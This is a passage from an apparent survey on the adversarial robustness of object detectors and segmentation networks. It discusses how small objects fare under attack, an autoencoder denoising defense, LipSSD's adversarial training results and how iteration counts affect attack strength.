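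Small objects are more vulnerable than large ones here too. Under attack on COCO with a limit of 4/255, the hardened Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 5.6% on small objects, which is 37% of its clean score, and 22.2% on large objects, which is 55%. Scores are averaged over IoU thresholds.

Some recent defenses have not been tested against any iterative attack. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to clean images with a small network before detection. They tested this defense against Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture made without using the detector's gradients, and it raised a YOLOv5's mAP only from 16.4% to 17.0%. They acknowledge that they did not test gradient attacks or attackers who know about the defense.

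DAG is still used in robustness tests. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran 100 iterations of DAG, 40 of PGD and 50 of TOG against SSD detectors. Xie and colleagues designed DAG for two-stage detectors, but this white-box test shows that it can also be used against a one-stage detector. LipSSD limits how strongly the network's layers can amplify a change in the image. With adversarial training, its mAP on attacks not used in training was up to 15 points higher than that of an ordinary SSD with the same training.

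They chose the iteration counts so that each attack would reach its perturbation limit on every detector, but an attack that reaches its limit may still be able to do more damage with more steps. The PGD attack on the Cityscapes PSPNet could reach its limit in three steps, yet the network's score was 28.79% after ten steps and 3.95% after a hundred.
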